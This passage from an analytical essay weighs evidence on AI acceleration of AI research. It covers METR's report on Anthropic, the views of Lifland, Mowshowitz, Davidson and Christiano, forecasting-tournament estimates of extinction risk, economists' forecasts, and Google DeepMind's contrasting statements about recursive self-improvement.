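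His group's information is less independent than its funding. The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

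Anthropic supplied the evidence but kept most of what METR had found most informative out of the published report, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the removals and wrote that much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The report came out between Anthropic's prospectus and its first day of trading, when news of faster progress was unlikely to hurt the share price.

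Other commentators then drew on the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that Anthropic might be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, was more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he greatly shortened his estimate of the time until AI can do all AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then run away. METR, Lifland, Mowshowitz and Davidson all relied on Anthropic's data, so their conclusions are not four independent pieces of evidence.

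Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models from human feedback while at OpenAI, and later worked at the US government's AI safety institute. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures. He has less to gain from saying so than Amodei does, but he belongs to the same small circle, since METR began as a team at a research centre he had founded. He did not say what he meant by "high", and a takeover is not the same as extinction. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that one would kill most people at 11%.

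In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, ran a tournament in which specialists in AI gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Both estimates were far below Amodei's, but both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

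The superforecasters' mistakes on short-term questions do not necessarily mean that they were wrong about extinction too. When the institute reviewed the early results in 2025, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how dangerous they thought AI was. In another of its projects, worried experts and sceptics spent weeks examining each other's arguments. They began with very different estimates and, as Koçak and colleagues note, hardly converged. A good forecasting record does not seem to help anyone much in estimating this risk.

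Most economists have no stake in AI companies, although some of the best recent research on jobs comes from Anthropic's own staff. Economists tend to start from how earlier technologies spread, so they can underestimate one that behaves differently. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT assumed that AI would profitably take over or assist with a little under 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and estimated that it would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over that period. The 5% figure looks low after two years of rapid improvement in AI agents. Davidson has heard economists argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from accelerating research. He thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of that argument, but that the shortage could still matter later.

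Economists' caution has served them better in forecasting employment, since unemployment has barely moved. Developers and the people who test their models therefore deserve the most weight on what AI will be able to do in a year. Economists are the better guide to its effect on jobs by 2030, provided that they take the developers' capability forecasts seriously.

### One company, two impressions

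In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own research. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt adds that Google's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

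On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's current chief. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was explaining why Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

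Both statements could be true. Three of the four models came out after the October report, so AI may have begun to help more. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI was helping researchers design models, produce training data and find errors, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people. AI can do all of that without changing the overall rate of progress if people or computing power still limit it.

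But someone who read only the safety report would think that AI was not yet speeding up its own development, while someone who read only the interview, in a financial newspaper, would get the more alarming impression that it was. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report could oblige Google to adopt stricter safeguards under its own rules, whereas the same finding in a financial newspaper makes the company look like a winner to investors.

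The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's statement for the period it covers, because the report describes a measurement and he gave no figure for how much AI had contributed. If AI has since begun to speed up Google's research, the index should now be rising faster than it did before October, and Google could publish the index.
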